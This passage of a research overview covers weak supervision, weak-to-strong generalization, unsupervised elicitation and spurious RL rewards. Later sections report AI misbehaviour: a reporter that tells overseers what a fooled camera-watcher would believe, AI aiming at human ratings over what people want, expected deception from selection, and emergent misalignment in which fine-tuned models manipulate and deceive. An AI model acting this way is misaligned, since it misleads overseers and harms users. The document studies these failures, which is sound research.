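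Data programming infers the accuracies from how often the rules agree. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a short formula for this. Write each vote *v* and the true label *y* as +1 or −1, and let *a* be the average of *v* × *y*, which is the share of right votes minus the share of wrong ones. A voter who is right 70 per cent of the time has an *a* of 0.4. If two voters' errors are independent, the average product of their votes is

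*c*₁₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂,

because *y* × *y* is always 1 and drops out. The left side needs no correct labels. A third voter gives two more equations of this kind, and solving all three gives

*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃).

If three independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, any two of them agree 58 per cent of the time. Each *c* is then 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, and the formula correctly returns 0.4. Voters who were each wrong 70 per cent of the time would agree just as often, so the method also requires the assumption that the voters are better than chance on average.

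The next step combines the votes on each example into a probability and trains an ordinary model on these probabilities. An example with an 80 per cent chance of being a cow has a weight of 0.8 as a cow and 0.2 as something else.

Ratner and colleagues tested the use of rules as voters on three text-extraction tasks. Teams had already written rules for these tasks and applied them in a fixed order, taking the first answer. Using the same rules as voters raised the F1 score by 2.34 points on average. F1 combines the share of a model's finds that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. In another trial, a handful of bioinformatics researchers spent under eight hours writing rules, and the resulting disease tagger scored within 10 points of one trained on hand labels.

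The final model can also correctly label examples that none of the rules cover. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes software built on this method, gives the example "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 rules abstained on whether this sentence links magnesium to the disease. A neural network trained on the rules' labels for other sentences got it right, presumably because it had learned from wording that the rules didn't check.

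The theory behind data programming assumes that, once the votes are known, nothing else in an example gives information about the right label. The hurried labeller from the earlier arithmetic, who goes by the grass half the time, breaks this assumption. When that labeller says "cow", the label is always right for pictures without grass but right only 89 per cent of the time for pictures with grass.

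### Voters who share a mistake

Suppose two of the three voters at 70 per cent are copies of each other. They always agree, so *c*₁₂ is 1, while *c*₁₃ and *c*₂₃ are still 0.16. The formula gives each copy √(1 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 1, or 100 per cent accuracy, and gives the independent voter √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, or 58 per cent accuracy. The majority vote always matches the copies, so it is right only 70 per cent of the time.

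This can happen even when the labellers aren't exact copies. Suppose two labellers each label an independently chosen random half of the pictures by the grass, and a third makes random slips. Grass matches the true label in 80 per cent of pictures, as before, and all three labellers are 90 per cent accurate. The two who use grass agree with each other more often than independent labellers would, so the formula overestimates their accuracy.

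| Labellers | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| Two copies and one independent | 70%, 70%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 58% |
| Two who partly use grass and one with random slips | 90%, 90%, 90% | 95%, 95%, 86% |

In the last case the majority label is right 94 per cent of the time, but all the wrong labels are on pictures of a cow without grass or grass without a cow. Of those pictures, 30 per cent have the wrong label.

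*Snorkel* describes a more extreme case, with five identical rules that are 50 per cent accurate and five independent rules that are 99 per cent accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical rules are 100 per cent accurate and the others 50 per cent.

This happens because maximum likelihood selects the account that describes the votes in the fewest bits. If the identical rules are always right, recording the votes on one example takes 1 bit for the true label and 5 for the other rules, which then look like coin tosses. If the good rules are right, it takes 1 bit for the label, about 0.4 for their rare errors, and 5 for the identical rules, which the model treats as separate coin tosses. The wrong account therefore needs 6 bits and the right one 6.4. With four identical rules, the right account would need fewer bits than the wrong one.

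Users can tell the system which rules depend on each other, or the system can look for rules that agree more often than their accuracies would explain. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) reports that when researchers added copies of a random rule to a task about chemicals and diseases, a model with learned dependencies kept the copies from outvoting the real rules. *Snorkel* pooled 125 rules that participants in a user study had written to find married couples in text. Modelling the correlations gave an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual participant's rules. But on another task, performance fell once the model included too many correlations. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) found that adding dependencies that don't exist can cause substantial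 errors, even when those dependencies look sensible.

These repairs work when only some voters share a mistake. If all of them share it, like the tourists who caption water buffalo as cows, the formula only measures how consistently each voter applies the wrong concept.

### A weak model as the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked whether a capable model can do better than a single weak labeller. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people.

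They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, and used it to label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered,

(student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller).

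The fraction of the performance gap recovered is 0 if the student only matches its labeller and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one image experiment, the labeller was AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which got 56.6 per cent on ImageNet. A student trained on AlexNet's labels got 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5 per cent.

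The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even for very unequal pairs, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest labeller and largest student |
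| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labellers, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Going through two models of intermediate size, each labelling for the next |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

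Students outperformed their labellers in almost every setting, so a student can learn something closer to the intended concept than its labels are. The usual explanation is that pretraining had already taught the student much of the concept. The preference results are concerning, though, because that task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its labels. Ordinary training pulls the student's answer towards the weak label. The new method pulls it towards a mixture,

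target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1,

where *α* rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 early in training. Suppose the labeller puts the chance that a statement is true at 0.3 and the student puts it at 0.9. The ordinary target is 0.3. With *α* at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student barely moves.

This helps only if the student is right more often than the labeller when they disagree, since the loss also preserves the student's confident mistakes. The rounding also relies on some information about the answers, because Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch rounded to 1. That suits their balanced datasets but would be wrong for a rare category. The loss helped most when the two models were far apart in size, and did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students.

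### The same error rate with different mistakes

Students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their labellers more often than the labellers were right, so they had learned some of the labellers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

To find out how much the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues made several training sets by flipping enough correct labels to match the weak model's error rate. They flipped labels at random in one set, and in the others chose the longest questions, the shortest questions, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. Students trained on these sets differed widely in how much of the gap they recovered.

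A simpler experiment shows why. The researchers used one model's internal representations of science questions, each a long list of numbers. The weak labellers were linear classifiers that read only the first few numbers, and the student was a linear classifier that read them all. The student could therefore imitate a labeller exactly by ignoring the other numbers, and it was hardly more accurate than its labeller. When the researchers replaced the labeller's errors with randomly flipped labels at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a classifier that read 300 numbers, the student averaged out the flips but kept the classifier's systematic errors, so it was about as accurate as the classifier had been before the flips.

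In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every question giving the weak model's answer and asking what the student thought. The student could then copy the weak model just by reading that sentence. On average, it recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss, down from about 20 and 80 per cent on the original tasks.

The training curves also depend on the kind of error. With labels from a weak model, the student often becomes more accurate, then less accurate as it learns the labeller's mistakes. When the errors are on the longest questions, accuracy falls much sooner, as one would expect if length is a feature the student can easily use. With random errors, accuracy often keeps improving. On the preference task, accuracy began to fall before the student had seen every example once, so the fall came from learning a rule that predicted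 the labeller's mistakes on new examples, not from memorising individual labels.

On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the best moment, because the student can match weak labels better by learning the labeller's mistakes. The confidence loss considerably reduced the late fall in accuracy.

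Burns and colleagues point out that their setup may be too easy for the student. Their large models had no special practice at predicting small models' errors, while language models get a lot of practice at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. A model may therefore learn a human labeller's misconceptions more easily than it would learn AlexNet's or GPT-2's errors. Pretraining text also contains human discussions of many of the test tasks, which could make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this second concern, because its students had seen no class labels in pretraining.

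### When the teacher and the student see different backgrounds

A weak teacher's mistakes may also depend on which examples it has seen. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) worked out what happens when pictures of cows on beaches and camels on grass are rare. They call these pictures the minority group. Let ℓ be the minority group's share of the labelled pictures that the teacher learns from, *u* its share of the pictures that the teacher labels for the student, and *t* its share of the test pictures.

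In their model, both networks can represent the correct rule. The teacher makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and because it mixes the core feature with *p* − 1 features of the background. If the student represents backgrounds quite differently from the teacher, and gets plenty of pictures, their errors are proportional to

teacher: *p* + *M*(*t* − ℓ)²

student: 1 + *M*(*u* − ℓ)²

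where *M* measures how far apart typical and untypical backgrounds are in the teacher's representation. The student gains on its teacher when the second number is smaller.

If the student's pictures have the same mixture as the teacher's, *u* equals ℓ and the student's second term is zero, so the student always gains. If the mixtures differ enough, the gain disappears, however many pictures the student gets. For example, if 40 per cent of the teacher's pictures and 10 per cent of the student's are untypical, and the test is evenly split, the gain is *p* − 1 − 0.08*M*. With one background feature, this is negative when *M* exceeds 12.5.

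Giving the student a more balanced set of pictures can even make things worse. Suppose only 10 per cent of the teacher's pictures are untypical, the test is evenly split, *M* is 10 and *p* is 2. The student's gain is 2.6 if 10 per cent of its own pictures are untypical, but only 1 if 50 per cent are. The student in effect learns the teacher's rule averaged over the student's own pictures. The teacher is most reliable on the mixture it was trained on, so adding beach cows adds pictures that the teacher labels badly.

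Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real photographs, using five pretrained image networks as teachers and students. Their four datasets included Waterbirds and a set of cats and dogs pasted into indoor and outdoor scenes. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's gain grew with more untypical pictures. If the teacher had instead learned from the original lopsided data, the student gained when its own pictures were equally lopsided, but the gain shrank as they became more balanced.

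Their repair needs no record of which pictures are untypical. After the usual training, it keeps the pictures on which the student is most confident and retrains the student on the teacher's labels for them. It also replaces the usual loss, −ln *P*, with

(1 − *P*^*q*) / *q*,

where *P* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and *q* is between 0 and 1. The usual loss grows without limit as *P* approaches zero, but this one never exceeds 1/*q*. If the student gives the teacher's label a 1 per cent chance, the usual loss is 4.6, while the new one is about 1.4 when *q* is 0.7. A label that the student strongly rejects therefore has less influence.

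The repair improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was 7.0 per cent on Waterbirds, 4.3 per cent on a dataset of faces, 7.5 per cent on the cats and dogs dataset, and 11.7 per cent on ImageNet-9, which contains images of objects on mixed backgrounds. It was 21.1 per cent on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds.

When the teacher is biased and the student's pictures are balanced, the repair works partly by discarding pictures of cows on beaches, because the student is less confident about them. That makes sense when their labels are bad, but with correct labels these pictures could best separate cows from grass. The theory also covers only a teacher whose mistakes come from too little data. A labeller with a fixed wrong idea of what a cow is would keep making the same mistake, and matching the two mixtures would not correct it.

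### Consistency without labels

Since weak labellers can pass on their mistakes, some researchers have tried to do without outside labels altogether. The method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), called contrast-consistent search, looks for a representation of truth inside a language model. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe then turns the model's internal activations for each version into a probability that the answer is true. If *p*₊ is the probability for "Yes" and *p*₋ the probability for "No", training minimises

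(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the uninformative solution in which both are one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can satisfy these conditions as well as truth does. If the probe sets *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, the probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. Which property the probe learns must therefore depend on which one is most prominent in the activations.

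To test this, they took film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to chance. Many had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard ways of grouping data without labels, principal component analysis and k-means, failed in the same way, so the fault wasn't specific to this loss.

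A more realistic test added a character called Alice and her opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the probes learned her opinion rather than the truth on questions where the two differed. In models further trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice was more emphatic.

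The Alice example matters more than the banana example for a system trained on human text, because a model may represent what a typical person believes, or what an expert would say, about as prominently as what is true. All of these are consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency methods to have the same difficulty. Such methods can rule out inconsistent concepts but can't identify which of the consistent ones the designers intended.

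### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Each candidate set gets the score

*U* = *α* × Σ log *P*(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

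The weight *α* balances the two parts. Suppose the labels on 100 examples all follow one concept, and the model predicts each from the others with probability 0.9. The sum is then about −10.5. If the labels followed no pattern, the model could only guess, and the sum would be about −69. The penalty for contradictions stops the method from labelling everything the same way, for instance by not allowing "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to both be labelled true.

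Checking every possible set of labels is infeasible, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and fixes any contradictions among the labels. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The final labels serve as training data for the same model.

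| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherence method | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |
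| Guessing a blogger's gender from a post | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Human annotators scored only 60 per cent on the blog task, so the method drew on an ability that people could hardly have taught the model. The researchers also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with high-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. However, another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the test would have missed any mistaken preference that the reward models shared.

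The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. They had expected it to fail because nothing in the task indicated this criterion. Labels based on the sun would be coherent, but so would labels based on rhyme, mood or length. Without outside information, a search can find the concept that a model most readily applies to the examples, and the designers have to check that this is the one they wanted.

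Labels from the coherence method gave better results than equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which students of weak models generally learned more from labels with random errors than from labels with predictable ones. The results may differ because of who makes the errors. The coherence method's mistakes are mostly ones that the model would have made anyway, so they teach it little that is new, but a different labeller's systematic mistakes can spoil answers that the student would otherwise have got right. The coherence comparison also used labelled examples in a prompt, which left far fewer examples to average out random errors.

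*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that this method, debate between copies of a model, and repeated training on a model's own answers all optimize roughly the same objective, which is the likelihood of the model's behaviour as a whole under its pretrained version. This amounts to looking for the shortest description of the answers in terms the pretrained model already has. On this account, the methods should succeed when the pretrained model's expectations fit the process that produces the right answers, but they would favour a misconception over the truth if the pretrained model made the misconception more likely.

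Moral judgement is a harder test, because people disagree about the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the coherence method to four open models. On a collection of everyday moral judgements, the method's labels matched human labels at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. On a second collection, results varied with the kind of judgement. Mistral-7B's agreement with human labels rose from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on the test of utilitarian reasoning, which involves judging which of two events is more pleasant. The models may have a clearer concept of ordinary wrongdoing than of degrees of pleasure, or people may agree less about which events are more pleasant.

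Alizadeh and colleagues also tested 8,094 statements that a group has a certain right, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The models failed to affirm 12.0 per cent of them before any further training and 9.9 per cent in their chat versions, compared with 4.1 per cent with the coherence method. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wanted answer is always "true", which gives an advantage to any method that favours labelling similar statements alike, whether or not it has found a concept of equal rights.

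Ordinary benchmarks may overstate the performance of these methods in other ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) observe in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets often have no feature more prominent than truth, contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer definitely. When they built datasets that violated each of these favourable conditions, no method they tried did reliably well on any of the three problems. Superficial differences between the true and false answers in TruthfulQA, the source of the 90.9 per cent above, could also give the labels away. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tests for this by generating new pairs of answers in which the superficial features are reversed.

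One compromise is to label only the easy examples, where people can be trusted, and rely on the model to extend the concept to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess. Models trained only on easy puzzles did well on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Canavan and colleagues tested the approach on their own datasets and found that combining it with unsupervised methods recovered only part of the lost performance.

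## When a weak signal selects a concept the model already has

The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments probably outperformed their labellers because the labels only had to pick out concepts the students already had. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same idea to human values in a 2020 post, *Alignment By Default*.

### From trees to human values

A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest could predict anything that will happen in the forest, but nothing in it would mark which molecules make up a tree. A similar simulation of people would contain their values without showing where those values are. Wentworth concludes that someone who wants an AI to act on human values needs both a model that predicts well and a way to point to those values inside it.

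Neural networks often represent trees simply, as a single unit or a direction in the activations of a few units. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that still matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air drowns it out. A network can't keep track of every detail, so it should learn such summaries, and different networks should learn similar ones.

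He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values are part of the summary of a human, much as branching patterns are part of the summary of a tree. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later explained that by "human values" he had meant the things people care about, and raised the figure to at least 85 per cent. He was less sure about values themselves, because these can differ so much between cultures.

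### A window between too little information and too much

The human feedback used in training is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose the feedback is so noisy that it fits people's actual values about as well as it fits the process that produced it. A pretrained model that already represents those values can score well by using them. It could score slightly better by learning the raters' habits, but the noise might hide that advantage.

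The feedback therefore has to be good enough to point to human values but not good enough to reveal the details of the labelling process. Wentworth calls this range a window and warns that it "may not even exist".

In the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, training favours the rule that gives the shortest description of the labels. In an invented example, a model can choose among three rules. A crude rule differs from the judges' labels on 20 per cent of examples. The intended concept takes 10 more bits to describe and differs on 5 per cent, because the judges make systematic mistakes. A model of the judges reproduces those mistakes too, but may take even more bits to describe. The intended concept gives the shortest description only within a window of training set sizes.

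| Extra bits to describe the judges instead of the intended concept | Window with no random errors | Window with 30% random label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 23 to 3,500 examples | about 190 to 43,000 examples |
| 5 | none | about 190 to 220 examples |
| 0 | none | none |

Random errors hide the judges' habits for longer, as Wentworth hopes, but they also delay the point at which the intended concept beats the crude rule. How easily the model can represent the judges matters more. Even in the first row, with enough labels, a model of the judges eventually beats the intended concept. Real networks don't follow these bit counts exactly, so the table is only a guide to the direction of each effect.

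Wentworth put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming that the model has a simple representation of human values. His overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. Developers would have to try several objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. This favours systems that look right, so the main failure he expected was deception, whether or not anything in the system intended it.

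He still thought the approach was worth considering, because success would give people an AI that had a basically correct model of their values and could help design its successors. But nobody would know for certain that the approach had worked.

### Concepts that fit the labels better

A model that predicts text well has to predict what people say about their values, and different groups say different things. It probably has several concepts of what different groups say, alongside any concept of the values themselves. If the labels come from what people say, these concepts fit the labels better than a concept of the values does, and the more of them the model has, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. This moves the model from the first row of the table towards the last.

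When a reader raised this objection, Wentworth agreed and gave it as the reason for his figure of 10 to 20 per cent. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, probes learned a character's opinion of a film review instead of the review's sentiment, which shows that opinions can be prominent inside a language model.

One suggested remedy is to disable the model's concepts of what people say during training, on the theory that these are easier to identify than its concepts of values. But developers would have to tell the two kinds of concept apart inside the model, and anyone who could do that reliably would need noisy labels much less.

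Research on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem the Alignment Research Center set out in 2021, describes a similar failure with plain facts. In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people think they know the answer. The developers want the reporter to put the AI's own knowledge into words, but it might instead learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe.

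The two reporters give the same answers whenever the people are right. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the first reporter answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the second answers yes. If a trick like this fooled the people who labelled the training data, the second reporter fits the labels better. Adding random errors to the labels would make the difference in fit smaller but wouldn't reverse it.

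### How far human ratings go wrong

In a written dialogue from November 2023, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth and Eli Tyre discussed a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that people's rating mistakes are regular and easy to describe, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the mistakes. He also argues that an AI that perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them. Tyre asked why an only slightly wrong model of human preferences should be so dangerous.

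Wentworth replied that a slight error would be fine if it stayed slight everywhere, but that in many situations ratings are far from what people want. In one of his examples, someone spends 95 per cent of a day at a theme park standing in queues, but the queues make up about 30 per cent of their memory of the day. An AI that planned outings to get good ratings afterwards would have too little reason to shorten the queues.

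Tyre wasn't convinced that errors like this add up to a catastrophe. Training rewards some actions that only look good and others that are good, so an AI should pick up some of both motives. Tyre also suggested giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and camping trips, together with near misses, such as someone camping and hating it. Nobody has an exact concept of happiness, but enough examples might specify every aspect that matters. Tyre would accept an AI that decided people could be happy as computer emulations, but would be horrified by one that filled the world with unconscious imitations of people having fun.

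That example also shows a limit of the proposal. Ratings can fix only the aspects that raters notice, and raters can't tell a happy person from a perfect imitation of one. The distinction would have to come from the model's own concepts, as in Wentworth's original argument.

Wentworth expected an AI to learn a humanlike concept of happiness even without labels. But he thought that heavy training on ratings would make its planning aim at the rating process rather than at that concept. He describes Yudkowsky as more pessimistic, expecting such an AI to aim at some alien concept.

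### Rewards from a coin toss

One part of this argument is that a poor training signal can bring out something a model has already learned. Researchers tested this on language models in 2025, using signals that contained almost no information about the right answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method but replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. The starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

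| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model gave most often | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from the coin toss or the wrong answers, and some got worse.

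Part of the explanation was a behaviour that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Those solutions were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for solutions in ordinary language. Training with any of the poor rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90 per cent or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6.

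Code explains only part of the effect. When the researchers also withheld rewards from any solution containing Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that many wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them also rewarded mostly sound reasoning.

There is no such explanation for the coin-toss rewards. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of each group of solutions, so random rewards should raise the probability of each solution as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent, but a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. They argue that this favours whatever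 the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, accuracy went up in some runs and down in others.

### Memory, habit or ability

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: the Qwen models had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of them. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer test that Qwen could not have seen, its rate of word-for-word completion fell to zero.

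The team then generated new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs that Qwen models, but not Llama or OLMo, had memorised test problems.

Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat format lowered the Qwen base models' starting scores, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue similarly that before anyone claims training improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the original model prompted with a few worked examples. The revised abstract by Shao and colleagues states that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any real improvement in ability, and the 2026 conference version of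 *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards as a control for other experiments.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping or contamination explains the gains from random rewards. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, although clipping does make its answers more uniform. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to strong models giving few wrong answers, so that random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the question as open because these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

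Mao, Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). They tested copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of training on newly generated arithmetic problems. An early copy gained less than 1 point from either correct or random rewards. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly afterwards, once the training data included more high-quality and task-focused text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

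The model couldn't have memorised these problems, so contamination is at most part of the explanation. The quality of the rewarded answers can't explain everything either. When the team trained the last two copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later copy gained more. When both trained on the later copy's answers, for example, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9.

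The instructions in the prompt also mattered. With meaningless strings in place of the problems, one copy still rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in its best run when the prompt told it to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. Without those instructions, it never got above 23 per cent.

The method is unreliable. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four successful runs out of eight, and across twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Choosing the best run also requires correct answers, which the rewards were supposed to make unnecessary. Mao and colleagues add that the model may only have learned a more reliable way to produce answers it could already work out.

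These results support the part of Wentworth's argument about dormant abilities, but they provide little evidence about pointing, because a coin toss carries no information about mathematics or anything else. Random rewards helped when the model's existing habits and the instructions in the prompt already led towards right answers. A weak signal can just as easily strengthen a bad habit. OLMo2-7B-SFT, another version of OLMo, wrote code in 98 per cent of its solutions and was right less often when it did. The rewards for format and for wrong answers made this model worse until the researchers also discouraged code.

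### Narrow training with broad effects

Training sometimes selects a concept much broader than the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. When asked unrelated questions, the models sometimes endorsed harmful ideologies, gave manipulative advice or behaved deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical or risky financial advice.

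The effect seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the assistant. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used similar insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. A helpful teacher might write that code, whereas the original examples suited an assistant that didn't mind harming people.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, describe earlier work that supports this reading. One group found that a single direction in a model's activations, linked to a toxic persona, strongly controlled the effect. Another found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed a shared representation of misalignment. On this reading, the training examples selected a character that the model had already learned to represent from its pretraining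 text.

Tagade and colleagues propose instead that the training damages the assistant's original character without replacing it with a coherent bad one. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" a hundred times. Most gave dozens of different kinds of answer, often without naming their real developer, and most could no longer distinguish their own summaries from another model's. This is suggestive, but a model could give inconsistent answers about its identity and still have consistently bad intentions. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly unless the prompt asked it to answer as a Python string.

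The broad change may be easier to learn than the narrow one. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tried in 2025 to train models that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. For a given size of change to the model, the broad solution also fitted the training examples better than the narrow one, and random noise in the weights degraded it less.

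Consistent with this, Tagade and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art raised its average score on four measures of misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. The model learned the tastes with almost no misalignment when they added two things to the training: a prompt describing the assistant as malicious, which gave the model another explanation for the odd examples, and a set of the model's earlier statements about itself. The narrow solution therefore existed, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't found it.

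The change was also easy to undo. Training on another 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the examples contained correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general knowledge questions or practice at recognising the model's own writing.

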